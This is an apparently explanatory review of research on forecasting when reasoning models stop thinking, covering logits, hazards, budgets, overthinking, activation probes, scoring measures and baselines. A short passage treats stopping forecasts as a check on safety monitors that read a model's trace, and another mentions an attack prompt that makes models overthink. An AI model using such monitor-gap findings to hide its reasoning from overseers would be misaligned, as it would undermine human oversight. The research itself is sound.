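# Predicting when a reasoning model will stop thinking, and the internal signals that show it

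## How a reasoning model's thinking starts and ends

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before it answers. This working, called the chain of thought or trace, can run from a few sentences to tens of thousands of words. The trace ends when the model produces a special symbol called the closing tag, and the answer follows. OpenAI's o1 made reasoning models famous in 2024, but OpenAI kept the traces hidden. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 with visible traces and weights (the network's learned parameters) that were free to download. Most research on how reasoning models stop thinking has used open-weight models like DeepSeek-R1.

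Nobody sets the length of a trace in advance, so researchers have tried to predict it from the question, the part of the trace already written (the prefix), or the numbers inside the network.

### Tokens, logits and sampling

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words, punctuation marks and a few special symbols. The vocabulary of the Qwen3 models, an open-weight family from Alibaba, has 151,669 of them, according to the Qwen Team (2025), in *Qwen3 Technical Report*. Given all the text so far, the network computes a number for every token in the vocabulary, that token's logit. A formula called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. If $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$ and $T$ is a setting called the temperature, the probability that $v$ comes next is

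$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software that runs the model draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. This drawing is called sampling. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the tokens with the highest logits, and in the limit of zero the software always takes the top one. At the temperatures people normally use with reasoning models, the same question yields a different trace each time.

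### The thinking phase

Thinking starts with an opening tag, which either the model writes or the software inserts before generation begins. The software can also switch thinking off. In Qwen3's non-thinking mode, the response starts with an opening tag followed immediately by a closing tag, and the model goes straight to its answer. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models instead use markers that label one stretch of output as analysis and the next as final. *What Is Reasoning* (Ronacher, 2026) points out that the reasoning is ordinary text, whichever markers are used. The model generates it by the same process as the answer, and a program separates the two afterwards.

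Reasoning models learn to think at length during training. DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, with a prompt that asked for the reasoning inside one pair of tags and the answer inside another. It rewarded the model for correct answers and for keeping to the format. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel et al., 2025) reports that the average response grew longer as this training went on, while performance rose. Neither reward depended on length. Presumably the responses grew because longer ones more often ended in a correct answer, and the training did not separately teach the model when to stop.

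### Stopping is a next-token event

The closing tag is a single token in the model's vocabulary, so it has a logit at every position in the trace. Thinking ends at the first position where the software samples it.

A small example comes from Liu and Wang (2025), in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*. A man plants a lemon tree for \$90. Each year it bears seven lemons, which he sells for \$1.50 each, and costs him \$3 in water and feed. How many years pass before he starts earning money on it? The model, a Qwen network that DeepSeek had trained on R1's traces, worked out a yearly gain of \$7.50 and divided 90 by 7.5 to get 12. At that point the closing tag could have come next. The model wrote "Wait" instead, went over its calculations, declared them correct and only then closed the trace and answered 12. (After twelve years the tree has merely paid back its cost,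 so 13 is arguably the better answer. The second look did not catch this.)

Liu and Wang observed the same contest at many sentence ends. The closing tag often ranked among the ten likeliest tokens there, but words like "wait", "or" and "but" tended to rank higher. The logits tell us how lopsided such a contest is. Song, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkBrake*, a method for cutting traces short, use the fact that the sum in the softmax formula cancels when one divides one probability by another:

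$$\log \frac{p(\text{Wait})}{p(\text{closing tag})} = \frac{z_{\text{Wait}} - z_{\text{closing tag}}}{T}$$

Suppose the logit of "Wait" is 3 higher than that of the closing tag. At a temperature of 1, the odds in favour of continuing are $e^3$, or about 20 to 1. At a temperature of 0.6, they are $e^{3/0.6} = e^5$, or about 148 to 1. If all other tokens had negligible probability, the stopping probability, meaning the probability that the next token is the closing tag, would be about 5% at a temperature of 1 and under 1% at 0.6.

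If the same 5% chance recurred at every sentence end, the trace would run for another twenty sentences on average, but about one sample in seven would stop within three, and about one in eight would still be running after forty. So even a perfect description of the model's state at one moment may leave a wide range of possible stopping points. In real traces, though, the stopping probability changes. *The Termination Circuit* reports that in Qwen3-1.7B, the closing tag's logit stays far below the highest competing token's for most of the trace and jumps when the model writes out its final answer.

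A model can give some of the rival words a very high probability. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) took the hundred responses in its collection that used "wait" most often and found that the model had given the word an average probability of 0.88 where it appeared. That average covers only places where the word appeared, in responses chosen for using it often, so it overstates how likely "wait" is at a typical sentence end. Still, many of these detours were not accidents of sampling, since running the model again from the same prefix would usually have produced the same word.

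### Budgets and cut-offs

Users have some influence on the length of a trace. For example, the gpt-oss models are trained to respond to a prompt instruction that sets reasoning effort to low. But such an instruction only shifts the probabilities, and the model still has to produce the marker that ends its thinking. Even a request for an exact length may have little effect. Marjanović and colleagues found that R1 had difficulty keeping to token budgets stated in its prompt.

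Software outside the model has to enforce any firm limit on thinking by counting tokens and stepping in. When a Qwen3 trace reaches the user's limit, the software stops it and inserts a sentence saying that time is short and the model must answer now, followed by the closing tag. The Qwen Team did not explicitly train the models to handle this. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes a reasoning model from the chipmaker NVIDIA, for which the software waits until the next line break before stepping in, so that the current sentence can finish. With short budgets, the model often carried on as if still thinking and later produced a second closing tag of its own, so a closing tag does not guarantee that the thinking is over.

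Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, also made their model think longer. When it was about to stop, they appended "Wait" and let it continue, sometimes several times. They used the term "budget forcing" for both this and forced stops. Budget forcing raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 50% to 57%.

The model usually has no information about its limit. In the tests of *S1Arena-MM* (2026), for example, the model does not see its budget, so changing the budget only changes where the software cuts off the same trace. Cutting thinking short can lower the success rate. On *Sanzaru* (2026), a teamwork benchmark in which players must defuse a simulated bomb, Qwen-3.8-Flash succeeded 20.4% of the time with thinking switched off, 30.6% with a cap of 4,096 tokens, and 59.7% with no cap.

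Without a cap, a model may never produce the closing tag. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes this problem in two small models evaluated for comparison, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B. On a noticeable share of prompts, they reasoned until they filled all the available space and never answered. The Mellum2 developers settled on a cap of 32,000 tokens, which they called generous but arbitrary. They had no firm explanation for the problem, but suspected that the smallest models had received too little reinforcement learning on their own output, since larger models in the same families stopped much more reliably.

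### Overthinking

When a reasoning trace does end, it often ends late. In *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues describe an extreme case that they found while building a test of whether thinking is about to end. In a counting problem, nine baseball players each order one scoop of chocolate, vanilla or strawberry ice cream. At least one player chooses each flavour, more choose chocolate than vanilla, and more choose vanilla than strawberry. The task is to find the number of ways to assign flavours to players, then the remainder when that number is divided by 1,000.

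Qwen3-32B solved a problem about splitting nine players into three groups, then checked its answer 13 times before giving it. Only the splits 6-2-1, 5-3-1 and 4-3-2 fit. They allow 252, 504 and 1,260 assignments, a total of 2,016, which leaves a remainder of 16. The model wrote down 16 and never changed it. It said at one point that it was checking because 2,016 seemed small for such a problem, and later because competition problems sometimes have hidden constraints. Each time it returned to 16, it could have ended its thinking with the closing tag, but it generated another token instead.

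Milder versions are common. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (Huang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a mathematics problem on which a model had the correct answer after 500 tokens and wrote 452 more. In all three models examined, more than half of the correct responses continued past the first appearance of the right answer. A model has no answer key, so some of this extra thinking is checking that looks redundant only once we know the answer was right. But extra thinking can also do harm. Song and colleagues found traces that reached a correct answer and then replaced it with a wrong one.

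Overthinking is one reason to forecast when a model will stop, because every extra token takes computing time and keeps the user waiting. A company that serves many requests on the same machines could also schedule them better if it knew which were about to finish. Safety researchers often check on a model by reading its trace, and forecasting can test whether they are missing something. If a predictor with access to the network's internal numbers beats a capable reader of the text, those numbers contain information that the reader didn't get from the trace.

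### Activations and probes

The internal numbers in question are called activations. A network of this type, a transformer, consists of a stack of layers, 64 of them in Qwen3-32B. At every layer it holds a long vector of numbers for each token in the text. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how networks work internally, describe the path of these vectors through the layers as a shared channel, the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its results back to it. Leaving out some rescaling, the vector after layer $\ell$ is

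$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}$$

The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, one more multiplication converts the vector at the current position into logits. The closing tag's logit therefore depends on this final vector, and whatever raises it must have entered the stream in one of the layers.

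A probe is a small predictor that researchers train on these vectors without changing the model. They collect activations from many prefixes, label each prefix with the fact they want to predict, such as whether thinking ended soon afterwards, and fit the probe to the labels. A linear probe multiplies each number in a vector $a$ by a learned weight, then adds up the results and a learned constant $b$ to give a score, $w \cdot a + b$. Its input is usually the vector at the last token or an average over tokens. Because of attention, the last token's vector carries compressed information about the earlier text.

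An attention probe learns where to look. In the notation of *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026), with the activations of all tokens stacked as the rows of a matrix $A$, its score is

$$\text{softmax}(A\theta_q)^{\top} A\,\theta_v$$

The learned vector $\theta_q$ gives each token a relevance score, the softmax turns these scores into weights that sum to one, and $\theta_v$ acts as a linear probe on the weighted average. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) used an attention probe and a linear probe to predict R1's final answers to multiple-choice questions. The attention probe was right 88% of the time and the linear probe 32%, which is not far above chance.

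A probe may score highly because it has memorised its training examples, which is one of the standard cautions Belinkov (2021) sets out in *Probing Classifiers*. Researchers can check for this by training the same probe on random labels, which it can predict only by memorising them. *Reasoning Theater* ran this check and the probe's score fell to 28%, so its success with the true labels depended on information in the activations.

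A model may not use the information that a probe finds in its activations. Researchers train the probe after the model and on a different task, so the probe's accuracy shows only that the information can be read from the activations. Belinkov cites experiments in which probes recovered a property that was of no use for the task the model had learned. A probe for thinking length might do well by reading how many tokens the model has generated, since traces that have run for a long time are more often near their end, even if something else determines when the model stops. To find out what the model uses, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the closing tag comes sooner or later.

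## What a stopping forecast predicts and how it is scored

The same question can produce traces of very different lengths. Ivanova and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B how many three-digit positive integers have digits that sum to 7. In one trace, the model found the answer, 28, confirmed it by working through the possible first digits, and stopped after 685 words. In another, it found and confirmed 28 in much the same way, but then tried a third method, made and corrected an algebra mistake, tested smaller versions of the problem, and repeated its first calculation, stopping after 2,903 words. A predictor that sees only the question can therefore, at best, give the probability of each length.

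### The stopping time

The position of the closing tag is the trace's stopping time, $T$. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, treat the position where a text ends as a random variable, since it depends on which tokens the software samples. Let $h(t)$ be the stopping probability at position $t$, given all the earlier text and that thinking has not already ended. Statisticians who study waiting times, such as the time until a machine fails, call this the hazard.

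Suppose that a prefix is $s$ tokens long and we want the chance that thinking ends within the next $k$ tokens. Along any one continuation, the model gets past position $s+1$ without stopping with probability $1-h(s+1)$, past the next position with probability $1-h(s+2)$, and so on. The chance of getting past all $k$ is the product of these terms. But $h$ depends on text that the model has not written yet, so we have to average the product over the possible continuations:

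$$P(T \le s+k \mid \text{prefix}) = 1 - E\left[\prod_{t=s+1}^{s+k} \bigl(1-h(t)\bigr)\right]$$

Strictly, the average $E$ runs over continuations sampled with the closing tag banned, because the factors $1-h(t)$ already account for the chance of stopping.

If $h$ is 0.001 at each of the next 100 tokens, the chance of stopping within them is $1-0.999^{100}$, or about 9.5%. If $h$ is 0.2 at five sentence ends and zero everywhere else, the chance is $1-0.8^5$, or about 67%. In the second case, the model's next-token probability of stopping is zero in the middle of a sentence, even though thinking will probably end within 100 tokens.

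When continuations differ, the chance of stopping should be computed for each one before averaging. Suppose half of them confirm the answer, with $h = 0.2$ at each of the five sentence ends, and half find an error, with $h = 0$. The true chance of stopping is half of 67%, or about 34%. Averaging $h$ first, to 0.1, and then compounding it over the five sentence ends gives 41%. This is too high because continuations that confirm the answer tend to stop earlier, leaving a growing share that found an error. An equivalent formula from Du and colleagues avoids this mistake by recomputing the average stopping probability at each position, using only the continuations still running there.

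The forecast for the next token needs no extra computation, since it is the model's own $h(s+1)$. Forecasting further ahead is harder. Sampling many continuations would give an estimate of the average, but it takes far more computation than letting the model finish. A useful predictor has to estimate that average from the question, the prefix or the activations, without generating the rest.

### Five different targets

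Work on predicting length has at least five different targets. In a hypothetical trace, the model reaches its final answer at token 1,200, never changes it, and stops thinking at token 3,000. The predictor is given the first 2,000 tokens, and the user has set a budget of 2,500.

| Target | Correct forecast in this example |
|---|---|
| Total length | 3,000 tokens |
| Remaining length | 1,000 tokens |
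| Stopping within the next 100 tokens | No |
| Stopping before the budget runs out | No |
| Where the model could stop without loss | Token 1,200, already passed |

Total length and remaining length differ only by the number of tokens already written, which is known, but forecasts of the two can still get different scores. A predictor of total length usually makes one forecast per trace, while a predictor of remaining length makes one at every position. If every position counts equally, a trace of 10,000 tokens has ten times the weight of a trace of 1,000.

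Predicting whether thinking will stop within $k$ tokens may be easier than either. A predictor could do well by detecting when the model is wrapping up, even if it cannot distinguish other traces with 500 tokens left from those with 20,000.

The budget question has the same form, with $k$ equal to the remaining budget, but users usually also care whether the answer is right. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) forecasts three outcomes: a correct answer within the budget, a wrong answer within the budget, and no answer yet. One of its test questions asks for the least odd prime factor of $2019^8+1$, which is 97. Qwen3-8B answered 97 after 1,478 tokens in one run and 353 after 3,032 tokens in another. In a third run, it was still testing small primes when it reached the 4,096-token cap. Jiang and colleagues switched thinking mode off and prompted the model to reason step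 by step, so these token counts cover whole responses, but the same three outcomes apply to traces.

Ignoring unfinished responses can make a model look much better than it is. In the same tests, Qwen3.5-9B was right in 98% of the responses it finished but only 88% of all responses, because almost a tenth hit the cap. Qwen2.5-14B hardly ever hit the cap and scored 78% either way. Accuracy among finished responses is also hard to compare across budgets, since a larger budget adds responses that took longer to finish.

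Unlike the actual stopping point, the point where a model could stop without loss is not marked in the trace. Researchers find it by cutting the trace short at various points and making the model answer immediately, a method called forced answering. In the longer of the two digit-sum traces, the model probably could have stopped thousands of words earlier, which even a perfect forecast of its actual stopping time would not have shown.

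### One continuation is a noisy label

To train or test a predictor, researchers need the correct answer for each prefix. The method that takes the least compute is to let the model continue once from the prefix and record what happens. But if the model has a 60% chance of stopping within the next 100 tokens, the best yes-or-no prediction is "yes", and scoring it against a single continuation will count it as wrong 40% of the time.

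A resampling label fixes this by continuing the same prefix many times and counting the outcomes. With $N$ continuations and a true probability $p$, the standard error of the estimate is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. For $p = 0.6$, this is 49 percentage points with one continuation and 7 with fifty. Ivanova and colleagues used fifty continuations in their test of whether thinking is about to end.

The same problem affects forecasts of length. *Robust Length Prediction* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) ran each prompt 16 times on two older chat models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, and used the median length as the label. A typical prompt's responses differed from their median length by 12% to 18% on average, depending on the model and the type of task. Some prompts occasionally produced a response three or four times the median length.

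Wang and colleagues also measured how single-sample labels affect prediction error. Their predictor for Qwen had an average error of 61 tokens when they trained and tested it on medians, 66 when they trained it on single lengths but tested it on medians, and 81 when they used single lengths for both. So about three quarters of the apparent loss of accuracy came from testing the predictor against noisy labels, and a quarter from training it on them.

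This suggests that researchers with limited computing time should resample the test set first. For training, whether to repeat prompts depends on the task. Wang and colleagues found that, for a fixed total number of generations, a few repeats per prompt helped on long documents and chat, but running as many different prompts as possible once each worked best on mathematics.

If each test label comes from a single sampled response, even a perfect predictor will have some error. *How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026) estimated this error for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Across ten responses to each question, a response typically differed from the median length for its question by 30 to 35 tokens. A predictor that sees only the question cannot do better than this on average, but one that also sees part of the response can, because the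 response may already be following a long or short solution.

### Measures of accuracy

For forecasts of length, the usual measure is mean absolute error, the average number of tokens by which the forecast misses:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\hat{L}_i - L_i\right|$$

where $\hat{L}_i$ is the forecast and $L_i$ the true length. The best single guess under this measure is the median. Wang and colleagues show this by asking what happens when the guess rises from $a$ to $a+1$. The error grows by one token for every length up to $a$ and shrinks by one for every longer length, so the expected change is $2P(L \le a) - 1$. Raising the guess therefore helps until half of the lengths lie below it. If five traces have lengths of 900, 1,000, 1,100, 1,200 and 9,000 tokens, guessing the median of 1,100 gives an average error of 1,660. Guessing the mean of 2,640 gives 2,544, because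 the one very long trace has pulled the guess away from all the others.

A common measure for yes-or-no forecasts is AUC, the chance that the predictor gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUC depends only on how the scores rank the cases, so a predictor could have an AUC of 1 while giving every prefix at least a 90% chance of ending soon. Anyone using its forecasts would still have to choose the threshold above which a score counts as a "yes".

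Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study from OpenAI of how well monitors can detect properties of a model's behaviour, use a measure that includes this choice:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{true-positive rate} \times \text{true-negative rate}$$

A monitor that outputs "yes" at random with probability $q$ has a true-positive rate of $q$ and a true-negative rate of $1-q$. Their product, $q(1-q)$, is highest at $q = 0.5$, where it equals 0.25. A monitor that always outputs "yes" scores zero because its true-negative rate is zero.

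This matters for LLM monitors, which are language models that read another model's trace and make the prediction. Ivanova and colleagues asked one such monitor whether thinking was about to end, and it answered "yes" for 97% of prefixes, though this was correct for only half. Even if it caught every true case, it wrongly answered "yes" for 94% of the others, so its g-mean² was at most 0.06. Its F1 score, a more traditional measure that ignores true negatives, could have been as high as 0.68.

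F1 also changes with the proportion of positive cases, while g-mean² does not. This makes g-mean² better for comparing results across datasets, but it can overstate how useful a predictor would be on real traces. A trace of 10,000 tokens has only about 100 positions within 100 tokens of its end. A predictor that is right 90% of the time on both positive and negative cases has a g-mean² of 0.81, but if it ran at every position in that trace, only about 8% of its "yes" answers would be correct.

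The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if not). Unlike AUC and g-mean², it is worse when events forecast at 70% don't happen 70% of the time. Jiang and colleagues averaged it over all budgets up to their cap. On questions outside the training set, using information about the question lowered the score from 0.097 to 0.091. The gain is modest, though no predictor could have reached zero when the same question led to different outcomes.

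### Baselines

An average error of 50 tokens would be excellent for traces of 20,000 tokens but useless for answers of 30. To judge an average error, we need to know how well a predictor could do with little or no information about the trace.

The constant-median baseline always predicts the median of all the lengths in the dataset. Merzouk and colleagues compute that median from the test data itself, which makes it the hardest constant to beat. On their GSM8K responses, the baseline's error for total length was 59 tokens. A predictor that sees only the question cannot get below 30 to 35 tokens, so it has fairly little room to improve on the baseline.

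The countdown baseline forecasts the total length once from the question, then subtracts one for each token generated. Merzouk and colleagues illustrate both baselines with an invented four-token answer, for which the true remaining lengths are 4, 3, 2 and 1. The constant median baseline forecasts 8 every time, for an average error of 5.5. The countdown starts too high and gives 9, 8, 7 and 6, for an average error of 5. A probe that makes a new forecast from the activations at each token gives 6, 3, 4 and 1, for an average error of 1, even though its forecast rises from 3 to 4.

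A probe that beats the constant median may only be combining a rough guess from the question with a count of the tokens so far. If it also beats the countdown, the activations during the response must contain something that the initial guess lacked. The countdown can be too easy to beat on long traces, because it stays at zero once a trace outlasts its initial forecast. A tougher baseline would forecast the median remaining length of all training traces that ran at least as long as the current one has so far.

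### Shortcuts and selection

Prefix length is the most obvious shortcut for predicting whether thinking will end soon. To remove it, Ivanova and colleagues grouped their test prefixes into 500-token length ranges and balanced positive and negative cases within each range. A predictor that uses only length should then do little better than chance.

Some questions lead to short traces almost every time, so a predictor could score well by recognising the question. Ivanova and colleagues also balanced the cases for each question, allowing the numbers of positives and negatives to differ by at most one. If samples from one question are in both the training and the test data, a predictor can memorise typical lengths. Jiang and colleagues kept all the samples of a question on the same side of the split.

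A subtler problem is that traces still running at token 5,000 come from harder questions, on average, than those running at token 500. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, found this effect while predicting whether a model's answer would be correct. David trained probes on Qwen3-8B's activations at fixed points in traces capped at 512 tokens, using 750 easy and 750 hard competition problems from the MATH dataset. All 1,500 traces reached token 4, but only 566 reached token 512, and these came disproportionately from hard problems.

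The probe's overall accuracy fell as the traces went on because the easy problems, on which it did better, dropped out. Accuracy stayed nearly constant within the easy group and within the hard group, so the overall fall doesn't show that the signal faded. The 512-token cap may have added to the fall, since a trace still running at that point could count as wrong merely because it had not finished.

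Mixing easy and hard problems can also inflate a probe's score. At token 4, David's probe had an AUC of 0.84 overall, but only 0.77 on easy problems and 0.72 on hard ones. Qwen3-8B solved 85% of the easy problems and 32% of the hard ones, so the probe could presumably raise its overall AUC a good deal just by telling the two groups apart.

Stopping forecasts face the same difficulty. In the models that Jiang and colleagues fitted, the rate at which unfinished responses reached a correct answer rose early and then fell for all ten model set-ups tested. The fall may only mean that responses to the easier questions had already finished, so it doesn't show that a response becomes less likely to succeed the longer it runs.

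### Traces that hit the cap

Du and colleagues proved that a transformer of fixed depth eventually produces its end token with probability 1, because its bounded logits keep the stopping probability from falling below some positive minimum. (They also built a different kind of network whose stopping probability is never zero but shrinks so fast that about 30% of its texts would run forever.) In practice, this minimum can be far too small to matter, and common sampling settings that discard unlikely tokens can reduce it to zero. Some traces will therefore reach any practical length cap, leaving their stopping times unknown.

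Merzouk and colleagues left out responses that hit the token cap, because they reasoned that treating the cap as the true length would teach a probe to underestimate. But leaving them out also biases the data towards short responses. Suppose that seven of ten traces end after 1,000, 2,000, and so on up to 7,000 tokens, and the other three hit a cap of 8,000. The median of all ten is 5,500, however long the three would have run. If we drop them, the median falls to 4,000. Merzouk and colleagues acknowledge that their results hold only for responses that end before the cap, and cannot show whether a model's activations reveal that it will hit the cap.

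Survival analysis, the branch of statistics from which the hazard comes, offers a way to keep the capped traces. We may not know when they would have stopped, but we do know that they had not stopped by the cap, $C$. In a model fitted to the data, a trace that ends at $T$ and a trace that hits the cap have these probabilities:

$$\text{ended at } T:\; h(T)\prod_{t<T}\bigl(1-h(t)\bigr) \qquad\qquad \text{hit the cap}:\; \prod_{t\le C}\bigl(1-h(t)\bigr)$$

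Jiang and colleagues used a continuous version of this method, with separate hazards for correct and incorrect answers. It counts capped responses as evidence that $h$ was low up to the cap, but it cannot determine what would have happened beyond the cap.

A cap can even make lengths look predictable. In *Beyond Prediction*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a few prompts 20 times each on a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's traces. The standard deviation of the output length was 22% to 47% of the mean on everyday conversation, but at most 12% on hard reasoning questions. The researchers report that many of the reasoning runs looped until they hit the cap.

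## Forecasting the number of tokens left

Before thinking starts, a predictor has only the question and the model's activations from processing it. In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how well those activations predict the length of the reasoning trace. They used the MATH dataset, which sorts competition problems into five difficulty levels. They tested QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, and several open-weight models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters that DeepSeek trained on traces from its R1 model.

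At each layer, the researchers recorded the vector at the opening tag and fitted a linear probe to predict the number of thinking tokens. A vector of this kind contains thousands of numbers, so a probe has ample room to memorise its training examples. To limit this, they used Lasso regression. If $a_i$ is the vector for question $i$ and $L_i$ is the length of its trace, Lasso chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimise

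$$\sum_i \left(L_i - w \cdot a_i - b\right)^2 + \alpha \sum_j |w_j|$$

The second sum adds a penalty for every weight that isn't zero. A larger $\alpha$ sets more weights to exactly zero, so the probe uses less of the vector.

On the 10% of questions held out for testing, the correlation between predicted and actual length exceeded 0.8 across model sizes, and the later layers gave the best forecasts. One of the DeepSeek models reached 0.84, so a straight-line fit on the probe's forecasts would account for about 71% of the variance in length ($0.84^2$). But the correlation doesn't measure how many tokens a typical forecast was off by, since forecasts that were always half the true length would have a correlation of 1.

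### Plan or difficulty

Sheng and colleagues concluded that the models plan the length of their thinking before they begin, but a simpler explanation is that the probe detects difficulty. Reasoning models write more on harder questions, so a probe that detects difficulty will also forecast length, even if nothing in the network represents length or uses it to decide when to stop.

Difficulty could account for a lot of the correlation. Take a predictor that knows only a question's level and always guesses the average length for that level. Its correlation with the true length is

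$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{variance between levels}}{\text{total variance}}}$$

Predicting length from difficulty level alone would give a correlation of $\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 0.71, if the average lengths of the levels were as spread out as the trace lengths within a level. Questions within a level also differ in difficulty, so a finer measure of difficulty would do better. Sheng and colleagues do not report the correlation within each level, which would be the obvious check.

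Their other evidence fits both explanations. They averaged the activations for each difficulty level and subtracted the average for the easiest. The four resulting vectors pointed in almost the same direction and grew longer with difficulty, roughly in proportion to the extra tokens that the models spent. We would expect this pattern whether the activations encode a planned length or only difficulty. In another test, they altered 100 everyday questions with an attack designed to make reasoning models overthink, and the probe forecast much longer traces. This result is more interesting because the original questions had not become harder, but the attack also changed the text of the prompts, and the probe may have responded to that.

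Several later papers support the difficulty explanation. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that a model's output length follows human difficulty ratings more closely as its reasoning budget rises. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) trained probes to predict difficulty from the last token of the prompt, and the probes worked about as well on matched baseline models as on reasoning models. So the difficulty signal probably doesn't come from learning to think at length, although reasoning models could also have a separate length signal.

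The most direct test is in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026), which used a difficulty probe whose readings are logarithms of token counts. Probes for four models ranked problems almost identically, with rank correlations of at least 0.926, and surface features of the problems explained about half of the variance in the readings. Both results suggest that the probe picks up a property of the problem more than a decision by a particular model. The paper then shifted a Qwen model's activations at the prompt along the probe's direction. The readings at later layers moved up or down by about 0.19, a change of roughly a fifth in the predicted token count if the logarithms are natural, but the reasoning traces did not change in length.

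Sheng and colleagues did change the length of traces by steering along their own difficulty direction, but they steered at every layer and token. If steering works throughout the trace but not at the prompt, that would suggest that the model keeps adjusting the trace's length as it goes rather than fixing it at the start. However, the two experiments used different directions and strengths, so the comparison is only suggestive.

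Predicting whether an answer will be correct raises the same problem. According to *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026), most positive results in that field lack a control for difficulty. One remedy is to compare several traces from the same question. This can't help with forecasts made from the question alone, because every trace from a question starts from the same activations. Controlling for difficulty in those forecasts requires comparing equally hard questions that need traces of different lengths.

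### Tasks with and without a visible length

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *No Global Plan in Chain-of-Thought*, came close to such a control by testing twelve varied tasks, from competition mathematics and logic puzzles to reading comprehension and general knowledge. They used Qwen3-32B in thinking mode and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that they had trained on these tasks. The smaller model's traces were much shorter and more regular. Their predictor, Tele-Lens, uses a small nonlinear network to predict a trace's total length from an activation vector, so it can pick up patterns that a linear probe would miss.

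Forecasts of length made from the first few tokens of thinking were poor on most tasks, even for the specially trained model. The clear exceptions were Parity and Subsum. In Parity, the model receives a string of digits and determines whether a given digit appears an even or odd number of times. It works through the string one digit at a time, so a string twice as long produces a trace about twice as long. In Subsum, the model finds the largest total it can get from a list of numbers without picking neighbours, and its working also grows with the list. In both tasks, a predictor can do well by estimating the length of the input.

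The forecasts failed on Cycle, which has no such shortcut. In this task, the model gets a jumbled list of links between numbered points and has to determine whether a path leads from one given point to another. The length of the trace depends on the length of the path, which can differ greatly between two lists with the same number of links.

Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that the models have no global plan, but the results don't require that conclusion. To know how long the path in Cycle is, a model would have to follow it, which is most of the work of solving the problem, and the models did little better than chance on this task without written reasoning. A model could therefore plan to follow the links until it reaches the target or returns to the start, without any way of knowing how many tokens that will take. The results do count against the stronger claim that reasoning models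 generally set a length in advance. They also show that success on one kind of task can come from a cue that other tasks lack.

### Counting down through an ordinary response

Once the model has started writing, a predictor can also use the text so far. Merzouk and colleagues measured what this adds over the constant-median and countdown baselines described earlier. They predicted the end of the whole response in three ordinary chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Mistral-7B). Because they capped responses at 1,024 tokens, their results cover only short texts and provide little direct evidence about predicting the closing tag of a long trace.

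The forecasts come from two trained linear probes, each of which receives the activations of all layers at once. The Completion Length Probe forecasts the response's total length once, at the last token of the prompt. The Remaining Count Probe makes a new forecast at every token of the response. Two of the seven datasets are artificial and ask the model to count up to a number or down from it, so the question determines the length. The other five contain grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), exam questions (MMLU-Pro), trivia (TriviaQA) and problems that call for long reasoning (OpenThoughts-1k).

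At the end of the prompt, the Completion Length Probe beat a baseline that always predicts the median length, for every model and dataset tested. When Llama had to count down from a given number, the average error fell from 150 tokens to 5, so a linear probe can evidently use a number in the prompt to forecast length. The gains were smaller on the five natural-language datasets, where errors were 57% to 88% of the baseline's.

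For Llama on GSM8K, the probe reduced the error from 59 tokens to 42. If 35 tokens of error are unavoidable because of sampling, this is about 69% of the possible improvement. To find out how much of the improvement came from the wording of the question, Merzouk and colleagues fitted a regression that used the prompt's length and vocabulary instead of the activations, with extra weight on rarer words. This brought the error down to 50.5 tokens, a reduction half as large as the probe's. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* found a similar share for its difficulty probe. The other half may reflect something deeper about the question, or surface cues that a list of words misses, such as word order.

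The Remaining Count Probe beat the constant median in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. Its error was more than a token lower than that of the countdown, the more demanding baseline, in 13 of the 20, within a token of it in two, and higher in five. The table gives the average error in tokens on two of the datasets.

| Dataset | Model | Constant median | Countdown | Per-token probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
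| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 70 | 44 | 37 |
| GSM8K | Olmo-3-7B | 124 | 95 | 77 |
| GSM8K | Mistral-7B | 92 | 83 | 67 |
| OpenThoughts-1k | Llama-3.1-8B | 188 | 129 | 131 |
| OpenThoughts-1k | Olmo-3-7B | 219 | 192 | 196 |
| OpenThoughts-1k | Mistral-7B | 180 | 158 | 134 |

On grade-school problems, forecasts from the activations during the response are clearly better than the initial forecast. The improvement disappears for two of the three models on OpenThoughts-1k, the dataset most like the work of a reasoning model. Too little training data may explain this, since the probe had only 800 training prompts and the cap removed 37.5% of Llama's responses to them. The countdown also has an advantage because it uses the exact number of tokens written so far, which the probe has to estimate from the activations.

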